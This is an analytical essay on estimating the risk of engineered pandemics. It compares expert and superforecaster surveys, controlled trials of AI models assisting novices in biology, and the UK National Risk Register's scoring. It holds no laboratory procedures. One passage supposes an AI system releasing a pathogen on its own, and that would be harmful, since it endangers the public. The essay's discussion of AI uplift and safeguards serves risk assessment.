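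The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake before the five years were up, suggesting that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the estimates to be valid. A 10% forecast can be valid even if no attack happens. In 2008 a US commission made a stronger forecast, that a terrorist attack with some weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). Lugar had put the combined risk of all four kinds of attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but Booker and colleagues could not work out how he got those figures from the survey answers.

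Lugar warned readers that his survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it left the warning out. A literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that used the survey's averages to discuss how much to spend on defence. That paper gave 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

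The second poll is the Oxford survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For pandemics, they asked how many people the single biggest one would kill.

| Single biggest pandemic before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
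|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but they thought an engineered one was 40 times as likely to cause extinction. Most of the high estimates of extinction risk depend on this belief that engineered pandemics have a much heavier tail, but the survey did not record participants' reasons for it.

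Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero. Leaving out such answers could have raised the median substantially. If 30 people answered and another 10 meant zero, the true median would be roughly the tenth-lowest of the 30 answers instead of the middle one. The report plots individual answers but does not state how many people took part. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most specialists.

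### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but most of the experts worked on other risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 14 biorisk experts. Eight were graduate students and four were policy researchers. Six worked on health security, and only one listed synthetic biology. Seven of the 14 dropped out before the final survey, while 73 superforecasters completed it. The widely quoted expert figures of 3% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction are therefore medians of only seven people's answers.

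| Outcome by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.63% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |
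| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |

The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for natural pathogens and for the smaller engineered disasters. A planner preparing for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity would reach similar conclusions from either group's estimates, but someone concerned with extinction would not. Both groups thought biological risks were less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

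The tournament was meant to test whether discussion would bring participants' estimates closer together, but it could not test this for the largest engineered disasters. The organisers worried that written arguments about them might create information hazards, so they kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament. Participants answered those questions once at the start and once at the end, without giving reasons. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. The gap therefore grew from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. Williams reports that dropouts did not cause this, because the same pattern appeared among those who completed both surveys. Estimates for a catastrophe changed much less.

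Both groups also cut their estimates of extinction from *natural* pathogens about tenfold. Months of arguing about other risks may have convinced them that killing nearly all of humanity is hard. If so, the experts, unlike the superforecasters, seem to have thought that engineering could overcome the difficulty. Nobody wrote down an argument that would confirm this explanation.

Teams discussed the question about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity and questions about biological weapons. Participants with low estimates doubted that such weapons were very useful. They argued that an attacker cannot aim a contagious disease, that the weapons are expensive and difficult to develop, and that there are few examples of them working. One participant struggled to see why a state would choose them over bullets, poisons or nuclear weapons. Participants with higher estimates expected technology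 to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, and several thought attack would be easier than defence. They also pointed out that indiscriminate harm might appeal to a state that wanted a deterrent but had no nuclear weapons, or to a group that wanted to kill everyone.

One team identified two separate disagreements, one about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and the other about whether anyone would use it successfully if it existed. These correspond roughly to the laboratory and operational steps in Righetti's model. It is unclear from the written arguments which group held which view, because each team combined its members' reasons in a shared document.

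Historical base rates did not settle much either. Most teams counted only attacks that would have met the question's threshold, so their base rate for most questions on biological weapons was zero. The main exception was the question about a state attack that kills at least 1,000 people, for which they usually counted Japan's attacks on China. For natural pathogens, several teams noted that the historical rate implied a 20% to 24% chance of losing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' final median was under 4%, mostly because they trusted modern medicine and public health.

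The forecasts for specific routes are hard to reconcile with the totals:

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape kills at least 1,000 people | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Biological weapon kills at least 1,000 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Biological weapon kills at least 100,000 | 0 | 0.19 |

The experts gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million people by 2100, yet their median estimate for attacks killing 100,000 by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by others. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific routes to such a disaster. It also suggests that they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. They may also have expected most of the danger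 after 2050 or rounded a small number down to zero. If the first explanation is right, the overall estimates deserve less trust than the estimates for specific routes, because the overall risk should be the sum of the risks from each route.

### The 2025 study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters a narrower question about a much nearer date, namely how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey, which a news report carried by Wish Pittsburgh dates to between December 2024 and February 2025.

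These experts were closer to laboratory work than those in the tournament. The organisers recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. More than three-quarters had doctorates.

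After estimating the baseline risk, participants considered 13 scenarios in which an AI system had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. One scenario was based on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In others, AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus. Participants then estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

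| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The safeguards included keeping the most advanced AI models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and modify them, and protecting them against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. With all these safeguards in place, the median falls to 0.4%, reversing about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. This figure assumes that governments and companies adopt every measure and does not account for how likely they are to do so.

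The order of the second and third rows is surprising, because an AI doing well on a written test is weaker evidence of danger than an AI enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, yet the test result produced the higher figure. The difference between 1.25% and 1.5% is probably too small to mean anything when people are estimating such rare events, though the experts may also have seen the test result as a sign that AI was progressing quickly in general. The fivefold rise from the baseline is more reliable, because several of the other abilities produced increases of similar size.

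The spread of opinion is harder to see than the medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary charts, each median has a bar showing its 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. With 46 answers, the standard method gives an interval from roughly the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st-lowest. The 15 lowest and 15 highest answers could lie anywhere beyond that interval without affecting its length.

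Those outer answers could still make the mean, and therefore the expected deaths, much higher than the median suggests. Wish Pittsburgh's report attributes the risk estimate to "the average survey respondent", which could lead readers to mistake the median for a mean.

The panel also underestimated the AI systems of its own time. The median participant expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This error does not show that the baseline of 0.3% was wrong, because that figure depends mostly on attackers, accidents and how diseases spread, which the participants may have understood better than AI.

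### Two studies from 2026

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (2026), Sabra and colleagues used the Delphi method to have biosecurity specialists rank threats by how worrying they were. The threats involved natural and genetically modified pathogens that emerged naturally, escaped by accident or were released on purpose. The specialists tended to worry most about natural outbreaks, then about accidental releases of natural pathogens. Deliberate releases of natural pathogens came next, and accidental releases of modified ones worried them about equally.

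Of the 25 people invited, 13 took part, and seven of those considered themselves highly knowledgeable about synthetic biological weapons. The sample was small, and a ranking of concern combines an event's likelihood with its severity without showing how far apart the ranked items are. Somebody who thinks natural outbreaks are ten times as likely as attacks could give the same ranking as somebody who thinks they are a thousand times as likely. The result is useful evidence that these specialists did not regard engineered attacks as the main biological danger, but nobody can derive a probability from it.

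A much larger Delphi study is no more helpful for estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic, because its main results group biological weapons with other weapons and cyberattacks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts estimated a more than 10% chance that "weapons and cyberattacks" would cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so an expensive cyberattack would count.

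The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. If the risks were independent, there would be at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The categories overlap, so the implied combined chance is lower, but the uniformly high answers suggest that the survey format inflated small probabilities. Participants had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and people rarely assign zero to a level. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

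### The answers on one scale

Converting the answers to annual probabilities makes them easier to compare. The figures in this table assume that the risk is constant over the period each survey covered.

| Deaths required | Who answered | What they were asked about | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Numerous" | Lugar's panel, five-year median | Terrorist attack | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | Tournament superforecasters | Biological weapons, to 2050 | 0.7% |
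| 100,000 | Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 experts | Any human-caused epidemic, 2028 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | Sandberg and Bostrom's participants | Engineered pandemic | 0.4% |
| 80 million | Tournament biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen | 0.14% |
| 80 million | Tournament superforecasters | Engineered pathogen | 0.05% |
| 800 million | Tournament biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen | 0.04% |
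| 800 million | Tournament superforecasters | Engineered pathogen | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | Sandberg and Bostrom's participants | Engineered pandemic | 0.11% |

The estimates mostly fall as the death toll rises, as they should. The clearest exception is the 2008 survey. Its participants gave a billion deaths almost three times the probability that the tournament's experts gave 800 million, and about eleven times the probability that the tournament's superforecasters gave. The superforecasters' 0.7% is also odd, because it covers only biological weapons but is more than double the 2025 experts' figure for attacks and accidents combined. Four-fifths of the superforecasters' figure comes from attacks by states, which the 2025 experts may not have had in mind when answering a survey about AI and non-experts.

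None of these surveys isolated the risk of a deliberately engineered pandemic. The attack in Lugar's survey did not have to involve an altered pathogen or start an epidemic, and the later questions about engineered pathogens and human-caused epidemics covered accidents as well as attacks. If one accepts the experts' judgement, the figures for any human-caused epidemic are upper limits on the risk of a deliberately engineered pandemic. How much lower that risk is depends on how much of the danger comes from accidents and from unaltered pathogens, which the published medians do not show.

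### Who was asked

One critic of these surveys argues that nobody knows what virologists think about engineered pandemics because the tournament recruited people already worried about human extinction and the 2025 study had too few replies to be informative. The critic trusts only the survey by Sabra and colleagues and wants someone to poll a large, unbiased sample of virologists.

The tournament included 14 biorisk experts, of whom eight were graduate students and one worked in synthetic biology. Their final median for an engineered catastrophe was 3%. The critic wrongly describes them as 12 graduate students in synthetic biology and says their median fell from 1.15% to 0.8%. The 0.8% was the superforecasters' final median, so the mistake makes the specialists look less worried than they were. The critic describes the 2025 panel accurately, but calls the event it considered a "biological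 catastrophe", which is a strong term for a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

The critic also found only three relevant studies and missed an older and much larger one. The National Academies invited 10,000 members of a US scientific society to answer questions on biosecurity, including the risk of bioterrorism, and 1,570 life scientists completed the survey. The survey is less useful as a guide to current opinion because of its age, but it shows that a broad survey of biologists is possible.

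The organisers largely agree with the main criticism of the tournament. In reply to a reader's question, Williams wrote that they had recruited some experts through a forum of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, and through organisations that work on those risks. They therefore expected their biorisk experts to be more worried than people at an ordinary conference on global health security. They added that it was unclear what a representative sample of biosecurity experts would look like. "Biorisk" is a loose label, but a representative sample of virologists is easier to define. Ackerman and colleagues contacted more than a thousand experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, for their survey on the origins of COVID-19.

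The main objection to the 2025 study is its low response rate. The organisers invited about 1,500 people and told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. Only 46, or 3%, finished. People willing to spend that long on the subject may well be unusually concerned about it, though some may have joined because they thought the danger was exaggerated.

A low response rate causes bias only if those who declined hold different views, but at 3% a difference would matter a great deal. Suppose the participants' average estimate was 0.3% and everyone else's was 0.1%. The average for all those invited would then be 0.106%, almost the same as for those who declined. With a 15% response rate, as in the surveys by Ackerman and colleagues and the National Academies, the overall average would still be only 0.13%. Organisers would learn more by putting one short question to a random sample of those who declined.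 If their answers resembled the participants', the low response rate would matter much less.

The superforecasters offer a partial check on bias in the choice of experts, since the organisers chose them for their record on geopolitical questions, not their interest in biology. Their answers in 2025 were similar to the experts', which suggests that the result did not come only from worried biologists. The check is weaker for extinction, where the estimates of the tournament's two groups differed a hundredfold. A biased choice of experts could therefore distort estimates of extinction far more than estimates of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

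Some who replied to the critic doubted that virologists were the right people to ask about the whole risk. Virologists know how difficult the laboratory work is, but they have no special knowledge of how many people want to cause an epidemic or how quickly AI will improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise in which superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance more accurately than virology or biosecurity experts did. That result is a reason not to simply replace the existing panels with virologists.

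Others suggested asking virologists only about the steps they understand, such as whether a beginner could carry out particular techniques, and asking people who study terrorism or AI about the rest. That would suit a model like Righetti's, in which laboratory success is one of the least certain factors. It would also be less work for each participant than 15 hours of forecasting, so more of them might reply.

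## Revising the estimates when evidence on AI assistance arrives

Nobody can check a forecast of an engineered pandemic without waiting for one, but researchers can measure uplift, the improvement in people's work when they use AI, which many of the forecasts depend on. They give one group an AI system and another only the internet, set both the same tasks, and compare the results. To connect uplift with risk, they ask forecasters how much a particular result would change their estimates. Each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event has happened.

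Let E be a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and let C mean that AI reaches a certain score on a test by early 2026. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is a weighted average of two conditional ones:

P(E) = P(E|C) P(C) + P(E|¬C) P(¬C)

In the 2025 survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the median estimate of P(E) was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test (C). Someone who held both estimates could not have given C more than a 20% chance, because 1.5% × 20% is already 0.3%. If they gave C a 10% chance, futures with C would contribute 0.15 percentage points to P(E). The other 0.15 would have to come from futures without C, which makes P(E|¬C) about 0.17%. This forecaster should move to 1.5% on learning that AI has reached the score, and to 0.17% on learning that it has not.

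### A test result that came years early

OpenAI's o3 model met that condition by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Most participants had expected this to happen only after 2030. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, o3 also outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions by answering long written questions about biological risks well.

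Simply replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would still be a mistake, because a conditional forecast applies to someone who has learned only that C happened, and people learned other things at the same time. AI reached the score about a year before the date in the question, which suggests faster progress than the forecasters had imagined and is a reason to go above 1.5%. But they may have assumed that an AI able to do this would also be good at much else, such as guiding a beginner through practical work. If AI reached the score without that ability, the score indicates less risk than they thought. The same experts expected strong safeguards to remove most of the added risk in a similar scenario, so the right figure also depends on what companies and governments did next.

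Later forecasts suggest that people did not raise their estimates all the way to 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel after Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, approached it in August 2025. The virology result had been public for months by then, yet the panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This shows that 1.5% had not become the typical estimate, but not how much the test result changed anyone's mind, because the panel was mostly different people, who may have been less worried to begin with.

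### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site had approached the institute because it was running a trial of the ability that the written test left out. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked on general tasks in a real laboratory, with minimal instructions, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

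*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

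The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, also one of the trial's two senior authors, had modelled a scenario in which AI raised science graduates' laboratory success by ten points. The trial is evidence against a gain of that size from mid-2025 AI models, at least for beginners with only eight weeks to learn.

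AI seemed to help a little. More people in the AI group succeeded at four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 69% against 55%. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of 22. Using a statistical model that combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

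The trial also bears on a weakness of step models, which often treat the steps as independent. Of the three core tasks, one was open only to people who had passed another, so anyone who passed the later task had passed both. In the AI group, 18% passed that later task and 16% passed the remaining one. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, 2.9% (18% × 16%) would have finished all three. The figure for the internet group would have been 2.2% (12% × 18%). Nine people finished across both groups, compared with the four or so that these rates imply. The numbers are small, but they fit the argument that people who manage one difficult step are more likely than average to manage the next.

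### Much larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices answered questions and wrote code instead of handling samples. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

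AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures compare odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result does not show that the novices were better virologists.

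The size of the effect is uncertain because ten people supplied all the written answers, and everyone knew whether they had AI. AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, possibly because the participants had already received the most useful research paper. But the gains on the other seven sets are so consistent that chance is a poor explanation.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to bring evidence to a largely theoretical debate. The studies' results are compatible because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next, and that some practical skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

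Poor use of AI may explain some of the difference too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. In the computer-based study, AI alone often outperformed novices using it. More practice might therefore increase uplift, even if the models stayed the same. However, heavy AI users in the laboratory trial did no better than light users on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

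### How the forecasters did

Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Finished with internet only | Finished with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

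The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the groups' order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the institute's resampling checks.

Chance could explain part of the panel's error. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer finishers would have been about 9%. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer would have been less than one in a million, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. Their predicted ratio could still be right, because going from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold improvement, which is within the trial's wide confidence interval.

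Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents saw the trial's results and forecast again. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, nine raising them and 30 leaving them unchanged. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain the whole change. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

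A change of a tenth of a percentage point is small compared with the initial disagreement. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey. This narrowing is useful if people were responding to evidence, but seeing each other's answers could also have made their estimates more similar without making them more accurate.

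The institute also asked what a repeat of the trial in 2026 would imply. If 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, the median annual risk would be 0.7%. If half the participants finished, it would be 1.3%. If the rate stayed at 5%, it would be 0.3%.

The risk rises more slowly than the success rate because it also includes accidents, states and trained attackers. Suppose a share *f* of the risk comes from beginners and grows in proportion to their success, while the rest stays the same. If beginners become *k* times as successful, the new risk is:

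0.3% × (1 − *f* + *kf*)

A fivefold improvement gives a risk of 0.7% if *f* is about 33%, and a tenfold improvement gives 1.3% if *f* is about 37%. The panel's two answers are therefore consistent with each other, and both would fit a typical forecaster believing that roughly a third of the risk depended on beginners' practical skill. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by treating a large uplift as a sign that AI was improving in other ways.

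The panel did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the first trial, its members gave a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts could be too low or too high, since the earlier panel had underestimated AI on the virology test and this one had greatly overestimated what beginners would do with AI in the laboratory.

### The wrong people, too few of them, and old models

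Critics of the trial object that trained people are a greater concern than beginners. Trained people know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model long before beginners do. If so, a trial of beginners would give a late warning. Righetti's step model somewhat supports this view, because the small group of people with doctorates accounted for most of its baseline chance of an attack.

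There are many more beginners, however, and most of the growth in capable people in Righetti's AI scenario came from outside the group with doctorates, so uplift for beginners would matter a great deal if it arrived. The trial is good evidence about whether AI provides that uplift, but it gives little evidence about how much AI helps a specialist who is missing one piece of knowledge.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI assistance for trained biologists. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so random assignment could easily put the stronger ones in the same group. Having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, would remove most of that problem.

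The trial was also too small for what it had to measure. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rate without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group. The organisers say in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. A bigger trial would help. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because a comparison is most informative when a fair number of people succeed.

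Time is probably a bigger obstacle to that than money. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it estimates for one well-known set of written biology questions. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading AI models came out while it was running. METR therefore suggests repeating such trials about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

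The most serious objection is now the age of the models, and there is direct evidence for it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in November on a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI. They looked at a task that began with planning on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group got past this stage but only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

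The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%. If all 60 people who asked for materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That is an upper limit, since the people who avoided the bad advice were probably more able than the rest.

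Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters who gave the 0.2% estimate had not seen this analysis, so there is less reason to treat that estimate as current. The analysis doesn't provide a new one, because nobody has yet observed beginners using the newer models for the same work.

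### The evidence by December 2026

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but no repeat seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest study from the autumn is a small one in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices more than an existing model, Kimi K3. The novices planned a hypothetical project and did no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

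Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can hide a trend. If each of ten successive models raised beginners' success by 10% over the one before, every release would look harmless, but together they would raise it by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1^10). Comparing AI with the internet alone, as in the Active Site trial, would reveal that change.

Written tests have become less useful for tracking progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real risks. Developers are also starting to test skills closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published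 in November, introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI designed them to make AI more useful to scientists, so the scores are not an assessment of risk.

Anthropic's published conclusions are more alarming than the results of the 2025 trial. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as able to help people make known weapons but not develop new ones. Anthropic had reached the same judgement about Claude Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background but could not do the job of the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons.

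The company released both models with extra biological safeguards. It took a similar approach in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while biomedical organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

These conclusions do not contradict the trial, which tested models more than a year older. A company also has good reason to add safeguards before anybody has proved that beginners succeed in a laboratory. But the conclusions are hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that, as far as it could tell, Anthropic had last added an automated test for the higher threshold in May. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list a change to the definition of that threshold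 in August, so conclusions from before and after may not be comparable.

The judgements also do not translate into a probability. The 2025 experts gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, and the later panel gave 0.7% for a fivefold uplift. "Meaningfully help" could mean either level of help or something much smaller. Averaging the 1.5% for the virology test with the later 0.2% would not help, because the people who gave the 0.2% could already take the test result into account.

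In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that governments should decide in advance which evidence will lead to which action. For example, he proposes that if there is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, governments should expand screening by companies that supply synthetic DNA and laboratory services. He thinks AI has not yet removed the physical barriers between a written plan and a working laboratory. A repeat of the Active Site trial could test part of that claim if officials first choose a success rate that would count as proof.

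## How planners use the estimates

Governments have to decide how much vaccine to store and which laboratories to build long before experts agree on a probability. The UK government publishes part of its reasoning in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

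### The reasonable worst case

To score a risk, officials write one scenario for it, the reasonable worst case, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that every risk needs one because, without a common rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The guidance tells departments to base the scenario on material such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent.

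The published likelihood is the chance of the specific scenario described, so a department that describes a more severe scenario should give it a lower likelihood. Officials have to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include before they score anything, and that decision is itself a judgement about the tail.

The department responsible for a risk scores it. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of a natural hazard or accident over five years. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and estimate the chance over two years because such threats change faster. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the results (UK government (2026)).

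The bands are harder to read because they cover two different periods. The last two columns of this table convert them to annual probabilities, assuming a constant risk.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Annual chance, hazards and accidents | Annual chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
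| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13% |

The experts' median estimate for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, which would score 3 if all such epidemics were accidents and 2 if all were attacks.

The government gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a likelihood score of 4 and the top impact score, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. A likelihood score of 4 covers a range of probabilities wide enough to include quite different estimates. Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2% to 3% a year for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 falls inside that range, and Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of 1% is at its lower edge.

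A deliberately engineered pandemic has no entry of its own in the 2025 edition. It could come under pandemics or under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and accidental laboratory releases have a separate entry. To protect sensitive information, the government sorts the attacks into three groups by scale and publishes only the average scores for each group. Readers therefore cannot work out the government's estimate for biological attacks, let alone for attacks with an altered pathogen. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* states that the UK has never had a large-scale deliberate incident of any of these four kinds.

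### What a five-point scale loses

Any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths gets the top fatality score of 5. Each band below the top one is about five times as wide as the band before it. If the scale continued in the same way, a pandemic that killed 1% of the UK's roughly 69 million people would score 9, but it gets the same 5 as an attack that kills 1,001. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which draws on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the capped scales play down high-impact risks. This is a serious problem for engineered pandemics, because most of the expected deaths come from scenarios above the 1,000-death threshold, which all get the same score.

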